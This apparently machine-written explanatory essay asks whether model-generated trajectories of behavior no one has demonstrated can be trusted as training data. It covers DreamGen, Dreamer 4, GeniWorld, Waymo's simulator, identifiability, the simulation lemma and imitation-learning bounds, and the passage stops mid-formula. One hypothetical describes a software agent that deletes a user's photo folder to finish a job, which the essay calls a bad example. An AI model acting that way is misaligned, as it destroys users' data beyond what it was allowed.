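# Can model-generated examples of behavior that no one has demonstrated be trusted as training data?

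## What generated behavior is and what trusting it means

Generated behavior is a model's made-up record of an agent's actions, such as a video of a robot arm wiping a table, sensor readings from a drive down a flooded road, or a transcript of a software assistant booking a flight. Developers train robots, driving systems and language-model agents on such records because real ones are slow and expensive to collect and seldom include rare events. Some generated records show behavior that appears in no real recording, and people disagree about whether to train on those.

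In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 2,884 recordings of a humanoid robot, all showing it pick up objects and put them somewhere else. They took a video model trained on internet video and trained it further on these recordings. Given a starting image with a bottle in it and an instruction to pour, the model generated videos of the robot pouring. A second model estimated the motor commands that would have produced the motion in each video. A control network trained only on generated videos, 50 for each new task, scored 55 out of 100 on pouring. The same network scored 40 after training on the pick-and-place recordings.

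Jang and colleagues scored generously, giving half credit for picking up the bottle. Over their ten trials, a robot that lifts the bottle eight times and never pours also gets 40. Lifting alone can earn at most 50, so a score of 55 takes at least one pour. That is a modest result, but the robot had no recording of a robot pouring to learn from.

A *trajectory* is a recorded or generated sequence of observations and actions; for a language model, it is a transcript of messages, tool calls and results. In the notation of *RoboDream* (2026), a system for composing robot videos, a robot trajectory of T steps is τ = {(s_t, a_t)}, where s_t is the robot's state and a_t its action at step t. Each step also has a camera image o_t. A *demonstration* is a trajectory recorded from a person or an existing system doing the task. By this definition, the 2,884 pick-and-place recordings are demonstrations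 and the pouring videos are not, although many papers use the word for both.

The *generator* is the model that produces the artificial trajectories, and the *learner* is the model that trains on them. They can be the same model. Training gives the learner a *policy*, the rule (usually a neural network) that an agent uses to choose its next action.

A *world model* does a different job. It predicts what an agent will observe next, given what the agent has observed and the action it takes. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write this as

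p_θ(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t),

the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the present state and action. Usage is looser in practice. The DreamGen video model goes by the name "world model" too, though it takes a written instruction as input where the formula has a motor command.

A *rollout* is the trajectory produced when a policy acts step after step, in the real environment or inside a world model. *Coverage* is how densely the recorded data sample the situations and actions that matter. The humanoid's recordings cover picking things up rather well but don't include any pouring. Such gaps often occur where they do the most harm. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear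 in a fixed training dataset.

### What a generator can make up

A model can generate the consequences of an action, the action itself, or a written account of someone acting, and each of these goes wrong in different ways.

When a model generates consequences, the actions are given and the model predicts what follows. *DexTouch-WM* (2026), a study of robot hands with touch sensors, keeps the starting observations and the action sequence of a real recording and uses a world model to predict all the later camera images and touch readings. Simulated tools for language agents also generate consequences. The agent sends a query, and a language model makes up the reply that a database or website would have sent.

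The error to expect is *hallucinated dynamics*, consequences that look plausible but are not what the real environment would produce. In *Principia* (2026), a set of physics tests for video models, a third ball appeared from nowhere in one generated video of falling objects, and in another video two blocks on springs travelled similar distances despite their different masses. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, list further symptoms from a survey of 200 works: objects that vanish, geometry that drifts over long rollouts, collisions that defy physical intuition, and the same action having different results at different times. They attribute all these symptoms to the fact that a world model samples from the visual patterns in its training data and does not solve equations for how the scene evolves. Small mistakes also grow when the model takes its own predictions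 as input for the next step, a problem called compounding error.

Other generators invent the actions. Someone supplies a goal, and the model generates behavior that would reach it, as in the pouring videos. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), another survey, treats robot video generated from task prompts as a separate branch, because it shows how a task might go before anyone has worked out the motor commands. The typical fault is a mismatch between what the video shows and what the robot can do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a video can show a successful grasp without encoding the forces, contacts or intermediate movements the grasp requires. Inferring commands from video can also introduce errors, though perhaps it isn't the main source of them. When Jang and colleagues replayed their inferred commands in a simulator, they found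 that most of the problems came from the videos.

In the pouring videos, the model invented both the action (the arm's motion) and its consequence (the water's response). A mistake in the arm's motion probably matters more than one in the water if a learner is copying the arm. But a mistake in the water could be just as harmful to a learner that practices inside the world model and gets a reward when the glass fills.

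Written accounts are the least constrained kind of generated behavior, because nothing has to run for the text to exist. A language model can write a transcript in which an assistant refuses a dangerous request, or a short story about an assistant that admits a mistake, and another model can train on the text. A transcript may report that a command succeeded when it would have failed, and no visible physical error, such as a robot arm passing through a table, reveals the mistake. Accounts also contain a judgement about conduct, often unstated, which can be wrong even when every fact in the story is right. A model trained on such text may write the next batch, and over many rounds quality and variety can decline, a problem called model collapse.

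### Four senses of "never demonstrated"

The humanoid's recordings contained no pouring, but the video model's internet footage presumably included many people pouring drinks. A behavior that is absent from the learner's data but present in the generator's is undemonstrated only in the weakest sense.

In *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics*, Jang (2026), the lead researcher on DreamGen, describes a successor system called DreamZero. It attempts to untie shoelaces, iron and shake hands, motions that no robot in its training data performed. Jang credits the underlying video model, which learned from web video that is overwhelmingly of humans. The driving company Waymo (2026) makes a similar argument for a simulator that it built on Genie 3, a general video world model. Waymo says broad pretraining lets it explore situations its own fleet never directly observed, though other people's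 cameras may well have recorded them.

Generation in these cases is closer to translation than to invention, and translation has limits. Jang gives the example of picking up a credit card from a flat table. A person slides a fingertip under its edge, but a robot with a two-fingered gripper has to push the card to the edge of the table and clamp it from the side. Human videos often show the fingertip method but hardly ever the gripper method, so the generator has little to translate from. Jang also says that DreamZero's robot tends to approach from the right direction and touch plausible places but does not yet perform these motions accurately or reliably.

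A behavior can also be a new combination of recorded parts. *RoboDream* builds its videos this way, from a rendering of the robot's motion and pictures of the background and the objects. Both models may have seen every part, but it is uncertain whether the parts will interact correctly. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, measured this in a simulated two-dimensional world with eight types of object, such as balls, bars and jars. Each scene contained four of the eight types, which allows 70 combinations, and they kept ten of these out of training. With 600,000 training videos from six combinations, human raters judged 67% of the generated test videos physically abnormal. With 6 million videos from 60 combinations, they judged 10% abnormal. The larger training set also covered far more combinations, so the gain does not come from volume alone.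 Combining physical laws seems harder than combining objects. On the *Apple-π* (2026) benchmark, video models generally did worse when several laws acted in turn than when one acted alone, because the speed and position at the end of one phase have to carry over into the next.

The situation can also be familiar and the action untried. A thousand recordings of a kitchen may all show somebody lifting a cup by the handle, and none show what happens when the gripper closes on the rim. People who record demonstrations mostly do the task properly, so the data contain few clumsy, exploratory or wrong actions. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *World Action Verifier* why this is a bigger problem for a world model than for a policy. A policy can concentrate on good actions, but a world model also has to predict the results of bad ones, because a policy in training will try them.

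How far a generated action departs from the recorded ones matters a good deal. *WorldSample* (2026) generates "what if" variations on movements that a real robot has made, keeping the timing and action statistics of the robot's own policy. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) goes further, running its world model on entirely new action sequences and arm paths. The paper supports this ability with example videos and attributes it to earlier pretraining on data from ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks. So the actions may again be new only to part of the system's training data.

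In the strongest sense, undemonstrated behavior is behavior outside the data of both models. Kang and colleagues could test this because they trained their video models from scratch and knew exactly what was in the training data. In the simplest test, a ball rolls at constant speed. For speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest model they ran on all tasks had an average velocity error of 0.012, barely above the 0.010 that comes from measuring speed from video. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger models did not reduce it, and the models tended to imitate the closest training example. These were small models in a simplified world, but *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites evaluations from 2025 and 2026 that find the same imitation. It also reports that video models' internal states carry a readable signal of physical plausibility even when the videos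 they generate break physical laws, so some of the failure may lie in how the models turn that information into video.

Most published successes with undemonstrated behavior involve things that were missing from the learner's data but present in the generator's. They are good evidence that knowledge can pass from human video to a robot, but weak evidence about events nobody has filmed, where the generator has no knowledge to pass on. Better evidence about such events is hard to get by experiment, because hardly anyone can search a web-scale training set thoroughly enough to show that a behavior is missing from it.

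### Three claims inside "trust"

Trusting a generated trajectory can mean believing that it could really happen, that imitating it would improve the learner in the real environment, or that the behavior it shows is acceptable. Any one of these beliefs can be false even if the other two are true.

"Could really happen" has two parts, which Liu and colleagues separate with Bayes' rule. For a given present state s and action a, the probability of a next state s′ satisfies

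p(s′ | s, a) ∝ p(s′ | s) · p(a | s, s′).

The factor p(s′ | s) is state plausibility, or whether the environment might produce s′ from s. The factor p(a | s, s′) is action reachability, or whether action a fits that change. For example, a video in which a standing cup falls over shows a plausible change. If the commands paired with the video move the arm away from the cup, the change is not reachable with those commands. A viewer can't detect this mismatch from the video alone, but a learner that copies the commands will never knock the cup over.

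Realism does not determine whether generated data help. *DexTouch-WM* compared policies trained on 200 real trajectories with policies trained on 100 real ones plus 100 with generated consequences. The generated object motion and contact timing followed the real episodes, yet the benefit depended on the policy and the task. Unrealistic data can also help. The DreamGen videos lacked readings of the robot's own state, so Jang and colleagues filled in zeros at every step. The policies still improved, although no working robot reports all zeros while its arm is moving. In their manipulation survey, Wang and colleagues conclude that a world model that supplies training data should be judged by whether it improves real policies, however good its videos look.

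Whether the behavior is acceptable is also a separate question. Suppose a generated transcript shows a software agent that runs out of disk space, deletes a folder of the user's old photographs and finishes the job. Every command works as shown, and a learner that imitates it will probably complete more jobs, but it is still a bad example to teach. A physics engine can reject a robot arm that passes through a drawer, but someone has to judge whether the robot should have opened the drawer at all. If the generator supplies that judgement along with the example, its mistakes in judgement go into the training data too.

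There are roughly three positions on whether to trust generated examples of behavior that no one has demonstrated. One is that capable generators can already be trusted, because they have learned how the world works from far more material than any robot or fleet of cars will record. The strictest is that nothing beyond the recorded data should be trusted, because a generator has no information about what happens in situations nobody has observed. The third is that generated behavior should be trusted only if it passes an outside check. A *checker* (a proof checker, a test, a simulator, a person or another model) determines which trajectories to keep. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026), for example, replays every generated robot trajectory in a simulator and discards the physically inconsistent ones before a policy trains on the rest.

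## The case for training on generated behavior

The optimists' argument starts from the difference between how the world works and how anyone has behaved in it. A recorded trajectory mixes the two. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, write the probability of each step in a trajectory as a product,

π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a) · R(r | s, a),

where π is the policy of whoever was acting, T gives the next state s′ after action a in state s, and R gives the reward. Only π depends on who made the recording. Developers with a good model of T and R can replace π with another policy and generate trajectories that nobody recorded. A dropped glass falls the same way whether a careful waiter or a clumsy one let go of it, so recordings of either waiter help a model learn about falling.

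Güzel and colleagues want to combine two strands of AI research. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, found moves beyond human play, and it could practice because the rules of Go make an exact simulator. Agents trained on internet data learn far more about the world but mostly imitate what is in the data. A world model built from that data would give them a simulator to practice in. They tested this on a smaller scale by training a world model on recordings of expert, average and random play from seven simple video games, then training agents entirely inside it. On levels missing from the recordings, these agents did better than the best earlier methods.

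Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) test the separation more directly in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their system, Dreamer 4, includes a world model of Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, build and craft tools. They trained the world model on 2,541 hours of video but supplied the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only some of those hours. They measured how accurately it predicted the results of actions, on a scale from 0% (a model trained with no actions) to 100% (a model trained with all of them). With actions for 100 hours, it reached 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another.

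They also tried supplying actions for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape, but not for the Nether or the End, two regions with different blocks and terrain. The model still reached 76% and 80% in those regions. It had learned what the controls do in the Overworld and could apply that in regions it had only seen on video. It still needed the video, because a model trained without any footage of the Nether generated that region poorly.

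This matters because the web is full of video, but almost none of it comes with a record of motor commands. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), the paper on DreamZero, reports a relative improvement of more than 42% on unseen tasks from adding 12 minutes of human video or 20 minutes of video of other robots, both without recorded actions. In *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one model to predict video and another to infer actions, and join the two only when they adapt the system to particular tasks.

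The optimists also argue that collecting the missing behavior is often unrealistic. *World-VLA-Loop* points out that a robot learning by trial and error in the real world needs many attempts, someone to supervise it and put the objects back, and protection against accidents. Demonstrations need a person to steer the robot through every new task. Some events can't be arranged at all. Waymo has driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but it still describes encounters with tornadoes and elephants as almost impossible to record in quantity.

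### DreamGen: new tasks from pick-and-place recordings

The pouring robot described earlier is the clearest attempt to put this argument into practice on hardware. Jang and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, first adapted WAN2.1, an existing video model, to their humanoid. They trained only a small set of added weights, so that the model would learn the robot's body without losing what it had learned from internet video. This adaptation was essential. In a separate benchmark of new behaviors, automatic raters, instructed to fail any video in which human hands did the work, passed at most 2% of the unadapted model's videos. After the model was adapted to 100 robot recordings, human raters passed more than 70%.

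Next, the researchers photographed each scene with the object in different positions, and the model generated its videos from these pictures and a written instruction.

An *inverse dynamics model* recovered the motor commands from these videos. This network takes an earlier and a later frame, predicts the sequence of commands between them, then moves forward one frame and repeats. Jang and colleagues trained it on the pick-and-place recordings, where the true commands are known, and gave it no written instructions, so that it would learn only how the robot moves. It can label a pouring video because turning the wrist takes roughly the same commands whether the hand holds an apple or a bottle.

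Inferring actions this way is easier than choosing them. An inverse dynamics model can use the frames that follow an action, which a policy doesn't have when it picks the action, so the inverse dynamics model needs less training data to be accurate. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) illustrates this with an OpenAI project that labeled 70,000 hours of online Minecraft video using a model trained on about 2,000 hours of recorded play. The project's agent, described in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), could craft diamond tools after further training by trial and error in the game.

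OpenAI labeled videos of real play, while Jang and colleagues labeled generated ones. Using generated videos also had a precedent in UniPi, a 2023 system that *World Model for Robot Learning* describes, which generates a video of the task and then infers the actions from it. Jang and colleagues instead generate their videos in advance and use them as training data, so the robot doesn't have to run a large video model while it moves.

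In the last step, they trained GR00T N1, a general-purpose robot control network, on only the generated videos and inferred commands, and compared it with the same network trained on the pick-and-place recordings. On 14 new behaviors in the lab where those recordings were made, the network trained on generated data scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for the network trained on recordings. On 13 tasks in unfamiliar settings, the averages were 28.5% and 0%. Six of those 13 tasks were variants of picking and placing, so in unfamiliar settings the network trained on recordings failed even at the kind of task it had trained on.

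The abstract gives the number of new behaviors as 22, but the task lists contain 20 different ones. There are 14 in the lab and seven elsewhere, and watering flowers is on both lists.

These averages include the same kind of partial credit as the pouring score. The robot scored above 50 on six of the 14 lab tasks, so it must have finished each of those at least once. It scored 95 on watering flowers, which takes nine complete successes. Partial credit alone could account for its scores on the other eight tasks. Some of the criteria are also lenient. The robot gets full marks for "light candle" by bringing the lighter to the candle, and for "use vacuum" by making a sweeping motion.

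Like pouring, these behaviors were new to the robot but probably appeared in the generator's training data. The robot still learned them without anyone guiding it through the motions, as the optimists predicted.

In the same paper, Jang and colleagues adapted a video model on 1,200 human demonstrations from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks, and used it to generate 240,000 trajectories. A policy trained only on the generated trajectories succeeded 20.6% of the time, compared with 17.4% for a policy trained on 720 human demonstrations and 32.1% for one trained on 2,400. So the generated trajectories did about as well as one might expect from training on the original 1,200 demonstrations. They were more useful when combined with human data. Adding them to 7,200 human demonstrations raised success from 49.6% to 57.6%.

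Generating the trajectories took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time each. That is a lot of computing for a modest gain, but the computing required should fall and the quality should rise. When Jang and colleagues compared eight versions of video models, those that followed instructions and physics better also tended to produce better policies.

### Dreamer 4: practice inside a learned Minecraft

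A robot trained with DreamGen copies generated behavior, while the Dreamer 4 agent practices inside the generator, where it can find out what works. It does not play the real game until it is tested. Hafner and colleagues first trained their world model on the 2,541 hours of Minecraft that paid players had recorded for the OpenAI project. They then added a policy that imitates the players and a component that predicts reward. In the final stage, each practice run starts from a recorded moment. The policy chooses keys and mouse movements, the world model generates what happens, and the reward component scores the result. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that turn out better than expected, with a penalty for straying too far from the original imitating policy.

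Hafner and colleagues tried to keep dynamics and behavior separate. The policy can use the world model's internal state, but the world model isn't given the agent's current task. If it were, it might predict that a diamond would appear just because the agent was looking for one. They also trained the predictions on ordinary stretches of play, without the extra successful stretches that the policy learned from, which would have made the predictions too optimistic.

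The test was 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting with nothing in a new random world. The agents in both columns below use the same pretrained world model, so the difference in their results comes from the practice.

| Item obtained | Imitation only (% of episodes) | After practice in the world model (% of episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 27.8 | 39.5 |
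| Iron pickaxe | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The paper emphasizes the diamond, which no earlier agent had obtained from recordings alone. The agent obtained one in only seven episodes (0.7%), while every comparison agent scored 0.0%. The iron pickaxe is better evidence that practice helped, with 290 successes with practice and 169 without it. Practice also cut the average time to make the pickaxe in successful episodes from 17.0 minutes to 13.3.

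The players in the recordings had evidently mined diamonds. The recordings came with labels for game events, which Hafner and colleagues used to define 20 tasks and their rewards, and one of those tasks is "mine_diamond". The researchers also gave the agent a plan for the test, a fixed list of tasks that led from cutting logs to making an iron pickaxe to looking for diamonds. Only the agent's particular way of carrying out those steps was undemonstrated. In the terms used earlier, the situations were familiar and some of the actions were untried. The result supports a narrower claim than DreamGen's, but perhaps a more important one. Practice in a generated world produced a better player than imitation of the same recordings did.

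### GeniWorld and Waymo: new scenes and rare events

*GeniWorld* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models the robot separately from its surroundings. The shape and joints of a robot arm are known exactly, so ordinary graphics software can draw how the arm will move for any set of commands. The video model receives that drawing and predicts only how the scene responds. Gu and colleagues checked the design in simulation by training the model on plain tabletops and testing it on cluttered ones with different objects and layouts. Its error on a standard measure of image similarity was 0.144, compared with 0.366 when the same video model received the commands as numbers.

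Gu and colleagues then used the model to produce training data for a real two-armed robot. They started with 25 real demonstrations of each of four tasks (moving a bowl, folding a towel, placing a mug and opening a drawer), all on a clean table. They used image-editing software to move the objects in the starting pictures, swap them for others or add clutter. They then either replayed recorded actions in the altered scenes or had a person steer the imaginary robot by remote control, while the model updated the person's view about eight times a second. This produced 130 trajectories per task. Training on them together with the real demonstrations raised the overall success rate from 40.8% to 69.0%.

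The gains depended on what varied in the generated data. When the researchers spread the real objects over a wider area, the policy trained only on real demonstrations succeeded 37.5% of the time. Adding 65 generated trajectories with rearranged objects raised this to 62.5%, but adding 65 with varied scenery raised it only to 42.5%. This is a good sign because it suggests the policy learned from the content of the trajectories, not just from having more of them.

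The robot had demonstrations of all four tasks, so only the scenes and some of the movements were undemonstrated. A person chose the movements, either in the original recording or by remote control, and the model generated only their consequences. Someone who trusts generated physics but not generated decisions could therefore accept this data and still reject DreamGen's.

Waymo has the same aim for driving. Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own recordings, or reconstruct a recorded street and break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. Waymo started from Genie 3 and trained it further to produce lidar readings (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images. Its engineers can type in a change of weather, place other vehicles on the road, or rerun a recorded drive with different steering, for instance to check whether a car that yielded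 could safely have gone ahead. Waymo's examples include a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a truck facing the wrong way across the road. According to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), the company uses these simulated worlds to train its driving system as well as for demonstrations.

Waymo's examples are undemonstrated in several senses. The fleet has never recorded an elephant on the road, but there is probably video of one on the internet. The car that goes ahead instead of yielding takes an untried action in a recorded situation. Lidar readings of a tornado may not exist in anyone's data, so the model has to extend what it learned from ordinary video to a sensor that never recorded one. Waymo's announcement offers example clips but no measured effect on how the cars drive, so for now it is little more than evidence that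 a large company finds the argument convincing.

### What the case assumes

The equation at the start of this section separates the world from the people acting in it, but a trained model may not. It learns T only from actions people took, and people choose their actions for reasons. Hafner and colleagues saw the result when they had a person play inside Oasis, an earlier world model of Minecraft. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis generated large structures the player hadn't built. Players who place a few blocks usually go on to build something, and the model had apparently learned that habit as a rule of the game. The player could complete 5 of 16 tasks in the larger version of Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4, so better models can reduce the problem, at least in a game with 2,541 hours of recordings.

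The shortage of failures in robot recordings has a similar effect. *World-VLA-Loop* reports that current video models often show the robot succeeding even when its actions are slightly wrong, and WoVR, another system for training robots inside a video model, had the same problem. Broad video could plausibly make up for the shortage, since it contains many failures by other people in other places. But none of these four projects measured how many failures were in their generators' training data, or whether what the generators learned from them carried over to the robot.

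The comparisons are also weaker than they look. Jang and colleagues did not test DreamGen against methods that learn directly from videos of people, which might transfer some of the same knowledge without generated data. Gu and colleagues compared 25 real demonstrations with the same 25 plus generated data, but not with a larger set of real demonstrations. Both results show that generated data are better than no additional data, which may be the only comparison that matters to a developer who can't get more real data.

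In every case with a measured benefit, researchers measured it by testing the finished policy in the real environment (or, for Dreamer 4, the real game). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, treats real interaction or data kept out of training as a general requirement for judging a policy trained on imagined experience. Testing is easy for a task like pouring water, where a failed policy spills some water and can be discarded. It is much harder for tornadoes and wrong-way trucks, because developers can't easily arrange these events, which is also why they want to generate them.

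## The case against going beyond the data

The optimists' argument depends on a model learning T(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Sceptics reply that if nobody ever took action a in state s, the recordings don't show what it does there. A model will still generate an answer, which may look excellent but comes from the model's assumptions. Most of the theory behind this reply comes from offline reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn how to earn reward from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new as they do so.

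### Two worlds, one dataset

Suppose every recording of a warehouse robot shows it lifting a box by the sides. If the robot pulled on the lid instead, the lid might hold or tear off. The recordings would be the same either way, so more of them wouldn't show which would happen. In statistical terms, the effect of pulling the lid is not *identifiable* from the data.

*Rank Without an Oracle* (2026), a study of logs from games with several players, gives a short proof that logs can be insufficient to determine the value of an action no one took. In the logs, player 1 always chooses action 0. Two versions of the game differ only in what happens after action 1, which would give an average payoff of 0.50 in version A and 0.55 in version B. Both versions produce the same logs, so any test based on the logs returns "B" with the same probability x whichever version is real. The test is wrong with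 probability x if the real version is A and 1 − x if it is B. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so in the worst case no test does better than a coin flip.

The same gap makes failures hard to diagnose. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an agent guided by a world model does badly, recordings of its behavior may not be enough to tell whether the model was wrong or the agent planned poorly. The model can be exactly right about everything the agent did, with all the uncertainty in actions the agent never tried. Deliberately trying those actions can recover the missing information.

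Even recorded actions can mislead a model about what those actions cause. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) lists the conditions under which the recorded outcomes of an action equal the effects of choosing it. One is positivity, which requires every action to have some chance of occurring in every situation. An undemonstrated action fails this condition by definition. Another is exchangeability, which roughly means that nothing outside the recording influenced both the choice and the outcome. For example, if drivers brake when they hear a siren that the car's cameras don't record, a model trained on the video could wrongly learn that braking makes ambulances appear.

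*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that this second problem goes away in many tabletop robot setups, where the log contains the actions and everything the controller knew. It remains for human video, where another model has to infer the actions. So it is hardest to tell what caused what in the optimists' richest source of data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) likewise concludes that more clips widen coverage but leave physical causes and the probabilities of outcomes underdetermined, and it recommends experiments that deliberately change one thing at a time.

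Taken strictly, though, the argument rules out too much. No recording shows the cup exactly where it will stand tomorrow, and every learned policy has to cope with that. Some assumption always fills the gap, such as the assumption that nearby positions behave alike, and a good assumption can go a long way. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study a system whose next state is a linear function of its present state z and the action a:

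z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + noise.

If the actions in the recordings always follow a fixed rule a = Kz, the equation becomes z_{t+1} = (A + BK) z_t + noise. The data then determine only the sum A + BK, and a model can't separate what the action did from what would have happened anyway. But if the action varies even slightly in every direction for the same state, a model can learn B, provided it can also recover the state from its observations, which takes a further condition. It can then predict the effect of every action, including ones much larger than any in the recordings.

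The error on untried actions can grow in inverse proportion to the variance of the recorded actions in the direction where they vary least. If that variance is only 0.01, the squared error for an action one unit away in that direction can be 100 times the error in training.

All of this depends on the system being linear. A gripper's squeeze on a cup may be close to linear until the cup cracks. So it matters most whether the generator's assumptions still hold beyond the recordings. The sceptics' argument is weak for pouring, which probably appears in the generator's training videos, and strongest for events that nobody has filmed.

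### A model that rewards the wrong turn

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives a small example of how a wrong guess turns into bad behavior. An agent starts in region 1 of an imaginary world. Action a₁ eventually takes it to region 2, and from there action a₃ takes it to region 4, where it earns a reward of 1 at every step. Action a₂ takes it from region 1 to region 3, where every action has a negative reward.

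The agent that made the recordings rarely chose a₂, so region 3 barely appears in the data. The model's average error can be very low even if it is completely wrong about that region. In the example, the model assigns a reward of 20 to a state there whose true reward is negative. A planner that relies on the model chooses a₂ every time and does worse than the agent that made the recordings.

Delgrange and colleagues made up these numbers, so the example isn't evidence of how often this happens. But it does show why a low average error doesn't offer much reassurance, because the error is averaged over what the old agent did and the new agent behaves differently.

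A model can also treat two different situations as the same. In another of their examples, it merges two states because they look alike under the old policy. Action a₂ earns 2 in the common state and loses 2/ε in the rare one, which occurs with probability ε. Ignoring discounting, an agent that discovers the reward of 2 and always chooses a₂ will earn an average of (1 − ε) · 2 − ε · (2/ε) = −2ε, which is a loss. Similarly, a model trained on drivers who never brake hard may treat wet roads and icy roads as identical.

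Their remedy is to keep each new policy close to the last one by letting the probability of any action change only by a factor between 2 − C and C, where C is a constant between 1 and 2. With C = 1.5, an action that the agent takes 1% of the time can rise to 1.5% and then, after the agent has collected new data, to 2.25%. The action would need ten rounds to pass 50%. An action with a probability of zero stays at zero, which matches the strictest sceptical position.

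### Small errors over long rollouts

Sceptics also object to long rollouts, even when each step is very likely to be accurate. Suppose a world model has a 1% chance of error at each step, the errors are independent and nothing corrects them. The chance that a rollout of n steps contains no errors is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and under 1% for 500. GeniWorld's remote-control view updates about eight times a second, so 500 steps last about a minute.

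The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, turns errors of this kind into lost reward. It compares the same policy in the real environment and in a model with the same states and actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ makes each step count γ times as much as the one before, so roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. This number is the effective horizon. In every state, the model's reward may be wrong by at most ε_R, and its next-state probabilities by at most ε_T in total. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it, the policy's value V in the real environment and its value V̂ in the model then satisfy

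|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The effect of transition error grows with the square of the effective horizon, because a mistake can occur at any step and can corrupt every step after it.

This bound is loose. Its usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the real and predicted futures still share. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ survives t steps. This leads to a bound that no one can improve:

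|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The table applies both bounds to a model that predicts rewards perfectly but puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states at each step (ε_T = 0.02). The last two columns give the largest possible error as a share of the highest value any policy could have.

| Steps, or effective horizon | Rollouts free of errors | Original bound | Exact bound |
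|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 50% |
| 500 | under 1% | 499% | 83% |

An error of 499% is impossible, so the original lemma is useless at long horizons. The exact bound isn't very comforting either, because Lobel and Parr show that an environment with two states reaches it. The agent really stays forever in a state with a reward of 1, but the model gives it a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward.

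Both are worst cases, and errors do less harm in many real tasks. Zhu and colleagues show that a model can be wrong about every next state and still rate every policy correctly, if its mistakes don't affect the reward. They also show that an arbitrarily small error can change which of two nearly equal actions looks better.

The lemma is hard to apply to undemonstrated behavior because it assumes a known limit on the model's error in every state, and no recording can supply that limit for an action nobody took. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma with an extra term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. The survey also reports that some researchers keep rollouts in a learned model under ten steps because errors compound.

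### Copying an expert

A learner that only copies demonstrations has a similar problem, even without a world model. Ross and Bagnell proved the standard result in 2010. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, a task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The learner's total cost J(π) and the expert's total cost J(π*) then satisfy

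J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The learner can make a mistake at any of the task's T steps. A mistake may put it in a situation the expert never encountered, where it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the task. With an error rate of ε = 1% and T = 100, the learner can make as many as 100 more mistakes than the expert, which means failing at every step.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, propose a way to avoid this, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts for a while, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action. The learner retrains on the dataset with these labels added, and the cycle repeats. Its total shortfall relative to the expert is then about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over afterwards.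 If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when a mistake is irreversible, and the advantage then disappears.

One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A learner trained only on a person's laps kept falling off, however many laps it was given, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that had run into one had not learned how to get over it.

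Generated trajectories are meant to fill gaps in the demonstrations. DAgger fills them by asking an expert what to do in situations the learner actually reached, whereas a generator has to invent the situation and often the right response too. But DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training and a setting where the learner can safely make mistakes, such as a kart game but not a flooded road.

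The quadratic growth is also less inevitable than it seemed for years. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyze learners that train with logarithmic loss, a common training objective that heavily penalizes giving a low probability to what the expert did. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner uses one policy for all steps, and that the expert's policy is among the candidates. The learner's shortfall is then at most on the order of

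R · log|Π| / n,

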